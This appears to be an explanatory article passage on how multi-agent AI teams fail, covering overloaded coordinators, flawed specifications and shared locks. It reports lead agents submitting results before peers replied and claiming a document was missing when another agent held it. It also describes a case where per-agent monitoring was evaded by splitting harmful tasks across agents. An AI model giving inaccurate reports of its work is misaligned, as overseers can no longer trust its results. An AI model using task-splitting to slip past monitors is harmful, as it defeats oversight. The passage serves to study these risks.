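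A coordinator can also have too many duties. Lin's single executor had to plan, research, assign tasks, supervise workers, review code, edit it, merge it and decide when the project was finished. He attributes its erratic behavior to this overload. Dividing the planning among subplanners helped because each was responsible for only part of the project.

Larger teams make it harder for a lead agent to keep track of answers. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, lead agents often submitted the final result before their peers had replied, and this became more common as teams grew. Some leads reported that a document was missing when it was held by an agent they could have contacted but never did.

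Mistakes in central instructions affect the whole team. The architecture of Cursor's first browser could not grow into a complete browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. Vague instructions also led agents to spend time on obscure features. Carlini similarly warns that agents will solve the wrong problem if their tests measure the wrong thing.

Decentralized teams can have a single point of failure too. Cursor's agents had equal status but all depended on one lock, so an agent that failed while holding it could stop the others from claiming work. Giving the lock a time limit would reduce this risk without adding an orchestrator.

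A coordinator with harmful aims can be more dangerous than one that makes mistakes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone deliberately split harmful tasks among several agents. Monitoring each agent separately is not enough in such cases, because the harm is visible only when the tasks are viewed together. The case has no matched control and does not show how often a compromised coordinator would succeed.
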